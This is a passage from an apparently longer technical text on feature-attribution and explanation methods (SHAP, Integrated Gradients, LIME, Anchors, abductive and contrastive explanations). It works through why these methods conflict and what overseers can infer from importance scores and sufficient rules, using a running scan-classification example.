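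Explanations can also differ in whether they describe the model or the world in which people use it. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank that approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. The bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. It is true that if only the income changed, it would have to rise above 100,000. It is also true that an income above 85,000 would be enough in practice, because a higher income would also raise the savings.

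Sufficiency divides in the same way. Feature values are weakly sufficient if setting them guarantees the output as long as nobody interferes with the other features, and directly sufficient if they guarantee it whatever the other features are. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for the loan because they produce savings of 40,000. They are not directly sufficient, because the bank will refuse if the applicant then spends 20,000 of those savings. Beckers therefore proposes an intermediate notion, strong sufficiency, which specifies the features that people must leave alone for the guarantee to hold.

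Beckers proves that all three notions are equivalent if no input affects another. An overseer who edits a model's inputs directly sets each one separately, so the differences between the notions don't matter for questions about the model alone. They matter again when someone uses the explanation to advise an applicant.

A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary, as the tag was. Beckers gives a more troubling case, in which Billy rejects every religious job applicant and Cindy rejects every applicant who isn't religious. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the outcome, so a counterfactual test finds no discrimination, even though religion is the reason for every rejection.

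### How rules and counterfactuals fit together

For rules with an absolute guarantee, the link to counterfactuals is exact. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, and vice versa. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, trace this duality to earlier work in logic by Reiter.

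The proof is short. Take any set of features A and hold it fixed:

- If A doesn't guarantee the output, some input matches the original on A and gets a different output. The features that differ must include a contrastive set, and none of them is in A. So A fails to touch that contrastive set.
- If A fails to touch some contrastive set, changing that set can alter the output while A stays fixed. So A doesn't guarantee the output.

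A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. The abductive explanations are the sufficient sets that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Likewise, a set of features can change the output exactly when the remaining features aren't sufficient. This means the remaining features contain no abductive explanation, so the set shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation.

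The scan's two contrastive sets make the result easy to check.

| Features held fixed | Touches {opacity, tag}? | Touches {fever, tag}? | Guarantees the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tag | yes | yes | yes |
| opacity | yes | no | no |
| fever | no | yes | no |
| opacity, fever | yes | yes | yes |

In the other direction, a set that shares a feature with both {tag} and {opacity, fever} must contain the tag and at least one medical sign. The smallest such sets are the two contrastive sets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that algorithms use this duality to list explanations. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves that it also holds when some input values are unknown.

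An overseer can use this to check for a real contradiction between two explanations. The rule "opacity and fever guarantee the flag" and the counterfactual "without the tag and the fever there would be no flag" are both true, though they seem to conflict, and both include the fever. If the counterfactual instead cleared the flag by removing only the tag, it would share no feature with the rule, and one of the two would have to be wrong.

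The test doesn't work for rules with a weaker guarantee. Watson and colleagues examined a film-review model that classified "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Either "choose" or "even" alone was enough for a negative output when a placeholder replaced every other word. But replacing only "choose" made the output positive, although "even" was still there. These findings are compatible because the researchers had tested "even" only with placeholders around it, not in every possible sentence.

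A contrastive set also tells us less than people might expect from a counterfactual, because the output only has to change for some new values of its features. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger version that gives the new values and lists which other features must stay unchanged to guarantee a different output. For the scan, this list is empty, because removing the tag and the fever clears the flag with or without an opacity.

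### Different reference distributions

The scan's SHAP scores were based on the assumption that half of the reference scans carry the tag. If that share is p and the other two features stay at 50%, fixing the tag first raises the expected output by 3/4 × (1 − p), fixing it after one medical sign raises it by 1/2 × (1 − p), and fixing it after both adds nothing. With the usual weights, the tag's score is 5/12 × (1 − p), and each medical sign's score is 1/6 × (1 − p).

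| Reference scans with the tag | Score of the tag | Score of opacity, and of fever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.375 | 0.150 |
| 50% | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.042 | 0.017 |

The model, the patient and the output are the same in every row, but the amount to be explained changes. If 90% of reference scans carry the tag, the model flags nearly all of them, so this patient's flag is hardly unusual. An auditor who used the hospital's own scans as the reference could easily dismiss a score of 0.042, while an auditor with a national sample might get 0.375 and raise a concern. The features rank in the same order in all three rows, so comparing rankings would not reveal the problem.

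Other methods have the same dependence. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between its values in the input and the baseline, so a feature with the same value in both always scores zero. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, reports that a single method's attributions can shift when the settings for hiding parts of the image change.

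Two explanations can use the same reference dataset but fill in missing features differently. Marginal removal fills them in without regard to the fixed features, while conditional removal uses only cases that match the fixed features. Suppose the record also states whether the scan came from a portable machine. The model ignores this entry, but in the reference data all scans from portable machines are tagged and no others are. With the tag back at 50%, the scores are as follows.

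| Feature | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| tag | 0.208 | 0.135 |
| portable machine | 0 | 0.135 |
| opacity | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| fever | 0.083 | 0.052 |

Under conditional removal, the two features share the credit, because knowing that the machine was portable means knowing that the tag is present. Under marginal removal, a feature that the model never uses always scores zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) says that researchers once treated marginal scores as an easy approximation of conditional ones, until some argued that marginal scores were the better choice because they give unused features zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of weight and body mass index, where only marginal scores identify which of the two a model uses.

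The drawback of marginal removal is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a scan from a portable machine without the tag. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such inputs for two correlated features, and some fall well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither approach is better in general. Marginal scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data, and a different choice worked better in each of the paper's two examples, credit risk and biological discovery. An overseer may well need both. If a lending model doesn't use race but does use postcode, which is correlated with race, the marginal score for race is zero, but the conditional score may not be. The zero correctly shows that the model doesn't use race directly, but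 it can't rule out that postcode acts as a stand-in.

### Interactions and neighbourhoods

Even with the reference settled, the tag's importance depends on which other features are already fixed. Fixing the tag first raises the expected output by 3/8, which Herbinger and colleagues call its pure effect. Fixing it last adds 0, which they call its full effect. SHAP averages over all orders and gives 5/24. An overseer could therefore see any of these three numbers for the same feature, and each would be correct. The three would be equal if the features didn't interact.

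A more general account comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight attribution methods all replace the model f near an input x₀ with a simple model g, chosen to minimise

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

Here ξ is the random noise that creates variants of the input and so defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures the gap between the two models. The eight methods include the six that Krishna and colleagues compared.

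| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, with factors very close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | The input with random parts removed, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
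| KernelSHAP | The input with random parts removed, weighted to give SHAP scores | Outputs |

This fits the pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results, where the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. The two pairs can disagree even about a linear model. Suppose a lender's score is income plus twice savings, and an applicant has an income of 5 and savings of 1. The plain gradient returns the weights, which are 1 for income and 2 for savings, so savings rank first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns each weight times the feature's value, which gives 5 for income and 2 for savings, so income ranks first. Han and colleagues prefer methods that recover the weights, but an overseer who asks how much each feature added to this applicant's score would want the weights multiplied by the values.

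Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation of this kind is best everywhere. However well a simple model fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least the distance between f and the whole class of simple models. The proof works by finding an input where the explanation does badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it. In the scan example, every linear model differs from the correct output by at least 1/3 on at least one of the eight combinations. LIME's flat model fits the scan and its three closest variants exactly, but it is off by 1 for a scan with no opacity, fever or tag.

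The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the other neighbourhood can be far from the input and of no interest. The paper's experiments are more informative about ordinary use. The researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. A good method should rank features low only if altering them barely changes the output. When the researchers set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best, but when they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did.

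### Regions where explanations agree

If interactions and correlations cause the conflict, one remedy is to explain the model separately in parts of the input space where both are weak. Herbinger and colleagues propose a method called GRANITE that does this. One of their examples is a model that contains the term 3 × X₁ × X₂, where X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. The pure effect of X₁ is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel out, while its full effect is 3 × X₁ × X₂. Among inputs where X₂ is 1, both effects are 3 × X₁, so they no longer disagree.

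GRANITE finds such regions by growing a decision tree. It tries many ways to split the inputs on one feature, recomputes two kinds of explanation within each part, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It then splits the parts again, up to a set depth, and undoes splits that helped too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested it on three types of model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. A single split left 26% to 30% of the original disagreement between pure and full effects on individual predictions, and three levels of splits left 3% to 4%. Three levels left 11% to 16% of the disagreement between marginal and conditional removal. The regions also made sense, since the hour of the day affected rentals differently on working days, when they peaked at rush hour, than on days off, when they peaked in the afternoon.

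These figures come from one dataset, and the method works best when effects change abruptly. Smooth changes may require too many regions for a person to follow. A more serious concern for oversight is that each explanation now compares the input only with others in its region. If GRANITE split the scans by the tag, the model would flag every scan in the tagged region, every feature there would score zero, and all the methods would agree. The tag would then appear only in the region's definition, so an overseer has to read that definition as part of the explanation.

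### Several right answers, or a wrong one

Two runs of the same method can also return different, equally good answers. The solver's two abductive explanations of the scan were an example, but there can be far more than two. Suppose a model flags any patient with at least 10 of 20 symptoms, and a patient has all 20. Any ten symptoms then form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 of them. SHAP would give all 20 symptoms the same score if they were equally common and independent in the reference distribution. A rule that names ten symptoms doesn't contradict those scores, but readers might easily think the other ten didn't matter.

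Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) show in *Fair and Adequate Explanations* why this matters for fairness. A bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got a loan if she earned €100,000. That may be true, and it may also be true that she would have got the loan on her present income if she had been a man. If both are true, the bank can hide its bias by giving her only the first explanation.

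Bad estimation is different because more computation or a better search can expose it. Watson and colleagues used Anchors to find rules with a precision of at least 0.9 for 100 applicants in the German Credit dataset, and 14% of the rules fell short. That is close to the 10% risk of failure allowed by the default setting, but an overseer who sees one rule can't tell whether it is among the failures.

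Marques-Silva argues that explanation tools which treat the model as a black box, including Anchors, LIME and SHAP, produce unsound results. Part of that criticism is about what the tools estimate rather than how accurately they estimate it. For example, an anchor that holds for 95% of variants fails as an absolute guarantee, but it may still be a good anchor.

### Finding the source of a conflict

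A conflict can have more than one source, so it is worth completing all of these checks even if an early one finds something.

1. Write each explanation out as a full claim, including the output it concerns and whether it gives a score, a guarantee or a change. If the claims are of different types, both may be true. If one is an absolute rule and the other a counterfactual, check that they share a feature. If they don't, at least one is wrong.
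2. Look for bad estimation. Run the counterfactual through the model, test the rule on fresh samples, and repeat the attribution with many more samples. A counterfactual that doesn't change the output, a rule that misses its threshold or scores that keep moving all point to an error.
3. Repeat each method with a different random seed, starting point or order of features. If the answers change but each one passes the previous check, there are several equally good answers.
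4. Recompute both attributions with the same reference distribution and the same way of filling in missing features. If the conflict disappears, it came from the reference.
5. With those settings held the same, compare the effect of fixing the disputed feature first with the effect of fixing it last. A large gap means that the feature interacts with others, and the methods probably divide the shared effect differently.

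## What can be inferred from a feature's importance score?

People tend to infer from a high importance score that the model relied on the feature, and from a score of zero that it didn't. Neither inference is safe in general, even when the scores are exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. An overseer would be making the same inference if they concluded that a model didn't use a hospital's tag because the tag scored near zero.

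### A decisive feature that scores zero

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have published a series of small models for which SHAP scores are misleading. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang argued that SHAP can give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones. They call a feature irrelevant if it appears in no abductive explanation of the decision.

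The simplest example, which Létoffé and colleagues work through, has two yes-or-no features:

- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, the output is −1/2.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is 3/2.

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees that output whatever x₂ is. {x₁} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive set. If someone asked which feature accounts for the output, x₁ would be the obvious answer.

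To get the SHAP scores, suppose all four inputs are equally likely. The expected output is (1 + 1 − 1/2 + 3/2)/4 = 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, (1 + 3/2)/2 = 5/4 with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its gain from being fixed first and its gain from being fixed second each have a weight of 1/2.

| Feature | Gain if fixed first | Gain if fixed second | SHAP score |
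|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 1/8 − 1/8 = 0 |
| x₂ | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/4 + 0 = 1/4 |

The decisive feature, x₁, scores zero because its two gains cancel, and the irrelevant feature, x₂, gets all the credit. The scores are exact, so more computation wouldn't help. The misplaced credit can also be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the outputs −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, so that x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores α for any nonzero α.

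In a second example, a decision tree sorts inputs with three features into classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. One input gets class 1, and its value of x₁ alone guarantees that class. The three SHAP scores are 0, 0.083 and −0.5. Renumbering the classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 changes the scores to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, although the tree still sorts every input the same way. This is a good reason not to apply SHAP to class numbers. Explaining the probability of a single class avoids this particular problem.

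*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the critique beyond such small, artificial models to features with more than two values and models with several classes. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous regression models in which the decisive feature scores zero, so the problem can occur without sudden jumps in the output.

### How often the scores mislead

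These examples show that SHAP scores can mislead, but not how often. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports a count over every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. There are 65,536 such functions with 16 inputs each, or 1,048,576 decisions in total.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
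| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 1,664 |

The percentages make these problems look more common than they are, because a function counts if even one of its 16 decisions has the problem. An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in at most 10% of decisions, a relevant feature scores zero in at most about 4%, and an irrelevant feature comes first in about 0.2%. We can infer little about trained models from these figures, because trained models are not a random draw from all possible functions.

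The most common problem, and also the mildest, is that irrelevant features get nonzero scores. Suppose a second patient has an opacity and the tag but no fever. The scan model flags this patient's scan only because of the tag, and both medical features are irrelevant. With the same reference distribution as before, the tag scores 5/12, the opacity 1/24 and the absence of fever −1/12. The ranking is right, since the tag is well ahead. But an overseer could easily take the opacity's positive score to mean that medical evidence contributed to the flag. In fact, the model would still flag the scan without the opacity, and the opacity would not be enough for a flag without the tag.

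### Corrected SHAP scores

Marques-Silva blames this on the game to which researchers apply Shapley's theory, not on the theory itself. In that game, the value of a set of features is the model's expected output, which can rise above the actual output and fall back again, as it did when x₂ was fixed before x₁. These changes can be unrelated to whether the features in the set determine the output.

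The correction keeps the Shapley formula but changes what a set of features is worth. A set is worth 1 if holding its features at their current values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. If features are fixed one at a time, a feature's score is the share of all possible orders in which fixing that feature completes the guarantee. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that Shapley and Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

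In the two-feature example, x₁ completes the guarantee in both orders, so it scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the first scan, with all three features present, the tag completes the guarantee unless opacity and fever both come before it, which happens in two of the six orders. The tag therefore scores 2/3 and each medical sign scores 1/6. For the second patient, the tag scores 1 and the other features score 0.

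The second common reading is true of corrected scores, because a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Corrected scores also don't depend on how the classes are numbered or on how common each feature is. The tag's SHAP score for the first scan fell sharply as more of the reference scans carried the tag. Its corrected score is 2/3 however many of them carry it, because the score is based on guarantees that must hold for every possible input.

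But the corrected score is coarse. A feature gets no credit for raising the chance of the output from 50% to 99%, because 99% is not a guarantee. The score is never negative, so it can't show that a feature made the output less likely. And if only the full set of features guarantees the output, as may well happen with a complicated model, every feature gets the same score.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) takes up the critique and suggests other scores based on Shapley values. It also notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known method does it quickly in all cases as the number of features grows. Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features is therefore also hard to compute.

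A compromise that takes less computation keeps the expected value but replaces the model's output with 1 when it matches the original output and 0 when it differs. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0. According to Marques-Silva, this removes the problems that come from having more than two output values, but not the problems that also occur with yes-or-no classifiers. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes changes to existing SHAP software that also remove some of the known problems, with a negligible effect on speed.

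For complex models, the group built a tool called nuSHAP that estimates the corrected scores from a sample of inputs. It treats a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the original on those features also gets the same output. This check is fast, but its guarantee is weaker, since a set can pass only because the sample contains no counterexample. The scores also depend on the reference data again, because they can change with the choice of sample. Marques-Silva says nuSHAP is still a prototype.

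### Comparing the two rankings

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets. They explained 50 decisions per dataset, or 20 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. nuSHAP reused the samples that SHAP had drawn, so sampling can't explain the differences between the rankings. They compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. With their settings, first place has about half the weight, so two lists of the same five features in opposite orders would score below 0.2.

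| Dataset | Model | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.70 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.53 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.41 |
| adult | logistic regression | 0.37 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 0.21 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.20 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.17 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.12 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 0.05 |
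| MNIST | neural network | 0.00 |

These figures are based on ranking SHAP scores from most positive to most negative. Since corrected scores are never negative, ranking SHAP scores by absolute value seems fairer. Doing so raises the mean overlap on dna to 0.43 and changes the other means by at most 0.06.

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools. That is a fair description of the bottom of the table, but it is too strong for iris and mux6. Some of the low scores may also occur without any meaningful disagreement between the methods. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, many of them nearly interchangeable with their neighbours, so two methods could highlight the same stroke of a digit and still share none of their top five pixels.

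The two rankings estimate different quantities, and neither is known to be correct. The comparison is good evidence that a SHAP ranking is a poor guide to which features guarantee an output, but it can't show that SHAP is bad at measuring its intended quantity. Létoffé and colleagues say that the most significant conclusions in the many papers that rely on SHAP should be reassessed. Their evidence supports this for papers that treat the scores as a test of relevance, like the clinical-trial study, but not for all the others.

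### The case for SHAP

The best defence of SHAP is that it measures something different. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) describes this as how far a feature shifted this prediction away from the average prediction. In the two-feature example, the average is 3/4 and the prediction is 1, which leaves a difference of 1/4 to explain. Someone who learns x₁ first will raise their estimate from 3/4 to 1, and x₂ will then add nothing. Someone who learns x₂ first will raise it to 5/4, and x₁ will then bring it back down to 1. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ shifts the estimate by zero, which is consistent with x₁ guaranteeing the output.

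SHAP's defenders can also cite its uniqueness, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves again. One axiom behind such proofs, which is very important for oversight, requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that SHAP satisfies this axiom only with marginal removal.

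The counterexamples don't violate that axiom. In the two-feature model, x₂ changes the output whenever x₁ = 0, so the axiom allows it a nonzero score even though it didn't affect the output for this input. Under the axiom, a feature with no effect scores zero, but as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain in *Null importance*, a zero score doesn't prove that the feature had no effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. They don't claim that such cancellation is common, and they argue that a method should be judged by the question it is meant to answer.

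Direct replies to the critique are harder to find than general defences of SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues quote one paper that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but defends its use because it is effective, has contributed to discoveries and has been cited more than 34,000 times. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They're right about the citations, but a record of useful discoveries is some evidence that high scores are worth following up. Other researchers have accepted the criticism. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading importance scores among the known limitations of Shapley-based methods.

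The defence rebuts the charge that SHAP scores are wrong, but it is less reassuring for an overseer. Overseers usually want to know whether a decision depended on a feature, and they have little use for an average shift in the expected output.

### A theorem about what scores can reveal

Marques-Silva and colleagues built particular models with misleading scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result, whose final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It covers every attribution method that has two properties:

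- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference distribution.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal, but their proof doesn't cover it.

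They treat the overseer's problem as a statistical test. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray. The first hypothesis is that the output stays the same when the watermark's brightness rises by up to some small amount, and the second is that the output changes noticeably somewhere in that range. The overseer sees only the importance scores and chooses between the hypotheses using some rule, which may be randomized.

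The rule's specificity is its probability of correctly choosing the first hypothesis, for whichever model of that kind it handles worst. Its sensitivity is its probability of correctly choosing the second, again for the worst case. For any rule based on such scores, the theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Guessing reaches this limit. A coin flip gives 1/2 + 1/2, and always choosing the second hypothesis gives 0 + 1. So no rule that uses only these scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

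Three simple models show why. Let z be the brightness of the watermark, which is 0.8 in this image and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then requires the score to equal each model's output at z = 0.8 minus its output at z = 0.

| Model's output | At z = 0.8 | At z = 0 | Score | If z rises slightly from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | stays the same |
| \|z − 0.4\| | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | rises |
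| 0.8 − \|z − 0.4\| | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | falls |

All three models produce the same output for this image, and the watermark has the same importance score in each, even though one model's output doesn't depend on the watermark and the other two respond to it in opposite directions. By linearity, its score stays the same if each model's output also includes a sum of separate functions of other features.

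Suppose the overseer's rule is to answer "sensitive" with probability h on seeing a score of zero. The overseer is then right about the first model with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h. These add up to 1, and considering other models can only lower the worst-case probabilities of being right.

The proof extends this to any input, any score and almost any reference distribution. It starts with any behaviour near the input, adds a straight line outside that neighbourhood, and sets the line's slope so that the average output gives the desired score. This works because the score depends on the model's average output over the whole reference distribution, including the part away from the input.

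Conversely, two models that behave identically near an input can have very different scores. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues argued against plain gradients using a function that rises and then stays flat. On its flat part, the function behaves like a constant function, but Integrated Gradients gives its feature full credit for the rise and gives a constant function's feature none. This is a strength if the overseer wants to know how the output came to differ from the baseline, but a weakness if they want to know what would happen if the watermark changed slightly.

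Here an explanation can fail right around the input it explains, whereas in Han and colleagues' theorem the neighbourhood where it fails could be far from that input.

### The limits of the theorem

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model of a certain kind, but a rule based on scores could still do well on most of the models that people train. The proof also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say it could be adapted to discrete features with more than a few values, but that would still exclude the yes-or-no tag, which has only two.

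The class of possible models must also include bent lines like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such lines, but linear models cannot, so an overseer who knows that a model is linear can learn much more from its scores.

A rule based on the plain gradient can reach a specificity and a sensitivity of 1 if it only has to cover changes within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee, however small the neighbourhood, because their scores also depend on inputs further away. Gradients aren't better in general, though, because they can fail for larger changes, such as removing a watermark altogether.

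Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. For a suitable reference distribution centred on zero, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of the models. This shows that the problem doesn't require bizarre models, though the result covers only one family and one input, with a convenient choice of reference distribution.

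### Experiments on trained networks

To see whether real models behave better than the theorem allows, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (such as credit approvals and wine chemistry) and three of them sets of images. For each network, they took 20 test examples, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the results with what the importance scores suggested.

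They set two tasks. The first was to tell from a score's sign and size whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it. The second was to tell from the score's size whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases. They tried 40 thresholds for each task, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain poor results.

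SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no method did so on images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, though often neither did much better than guessing.

The results for tables are more informative than those for images. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel by 10% of its range will usually have very little effect on the output. The methods therefore had to distinguish between very small effects. A watermark covers many pixels, and an overseer would want to know what happens when all of them change together.

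As Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks also favour methods that look only near the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with distant inputs, so they may have failed at a question they were not designed to answer. But people use them to answer it, and the experiments are good evidence against doing so.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. If so, switching between these methods is unlikely to help much. Raskutti and colleagues confirm that a zero from Integrated Gradients doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel.

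*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If a tag and a machine type almost always occur together, one training run may produce a model that uses the tag, and the next may produce one that uses the machine type. A faithful ranking will then differ between the two models. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that scores for one version of a model still hold after retraining.

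### What a score does support

With marginal removal, a non-zero SHAP score proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, provided the score is calculated exactly rather than estimated with noise. This could help an auditor who has been told that a lending model doesn't use race at all, but it wouldn't show that race made a difference to a particular applicant.

Linear models allow much more. With marginal removal, the SHAP score of a feature in a linear model is

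weight × (value − average value in the reference distribution).

Integrated Gradients gives the same formula with the baseline's value in place of the average. Take the lender whose score is income plus twice savings, and the applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 1. If the averages are 4 and 1, income scores 1 × (5 − 4) = 1 and savings score 2 × (1 − 1) = 0. Both numbers correctly measure how much the feature shifts the lender's score from its average. Savings score 0 only because the applicant's savings are average, and one more unit would still add two points. An overseer who knows the averages can avoid concluding that the model ignores savings, and can recover the weight of any feature whose value differs from its average.

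The same reasoning applies to additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. In these models, a feature's score is exactly the difference between its contribution for this input and its average contribution. Laberge (2024) shows that when all explanation methods agree, they match the explanation of an additive model, so agreement between methods is more reassuring than a high score from any one of them.

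For other models, a high score is a reason to investigate a feature. It doesn't establish that the model relied on the feature for this decision, or that using it was improper. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts but still get non-zero scores from SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Suppose a scanner's background brightness distorts the measurement of an opacity, and the model subtracts it to correct the error. Brightness alone doesn't predict illness, so its high score could look like a sign of a spurious feature, even though using it makes the measurement more accurate.

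An overseer can infer even less from a low score, because the feature may have had large effects that cancelled out, or its value may be typical of the reference distribution. An overseer who already suspects the tag should change it and rerun the model, whatever the tag's score.

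## What can be inferred from a sufficient rule?

A sufficient rule with an absolute guarantee proves that the features in it are enough by themselves to produce the decision, which an importance score cannot show. {tag} is such a rule for the scan, so a spurious feature is enough to produce that decision.

A rule made only of proper features doesn't show that the model ignores spurious ones. {opacity, fever} also guarantees the flag, but a reader who sees only that rule learns nothing about the tag. The solver's result can depend on the order in which it releases features, so an overseer should release the proper ones first. If the spurious features are sufficient by themselves, the search will then always end with a rule made only of spurious features, because every proper feature can be released while the spurious ones stay fixed. A provider who releases the spurious features first will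 get a rule made only of proper features whenever one exists.

Two solver calls tell an overseer most of this without a full search.

| Do the spurious features alone guarantee the output? | Do the proper features alone guarantee it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Either group is enough, as for the scan |
| yes | no | The spurious features are enough, and changing only them can alter the output |
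| no | yes | The proper features are enough, and changing only the spurious ones can't alter the output |
| no | no | Changing either group alone can alter the output |

Even a case in the third row doesn't show that the model never depends on the tag. Suppose a model flags patients who have an opacity and either a fever or the tag. A patient with all three falls in the third row. But the same model would flag a patient with an opacity, the tag and no fever, and that decision would depend on the tag.

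### Four meanings of "sufficient"

These conclusions require a guarantee that covers every possible input. Researchers also call rules sufficient when they have checked much less.

| Kind of rule | Values the other features may take | How often the output must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | Any possible values | Always |
| Distance-restricted rule | Values close to the original ones | Always |
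| Anchor | Values drawn from a chosen distribution | In a set share of cases, such as 95% |
| Sufficient input subset | One neutral value each, such as the average | In that single masked input |

Anchors allow for error twice. Ribeiro and colleagues require

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where A is the rule, τ is the precision threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the true precision falls short of it. The rule can therefore fail for a share 1 − τ of the variants even when the search has gone well. High coverage doesn't make the rule any more reliable.

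Precision also depends on the distribution. If 90% of the reference scans carry the tag and half show a fever, the rule {opacity} has a precision of 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it qualifies as an anchor. It passes mainly because the tag is nearly always present to trigger the flag, even though the rule looks like a medical reason. If 95% of the scans carry the tag, the empty rule already has a precision of 0.9625, and the basic search stops before adding any feature.

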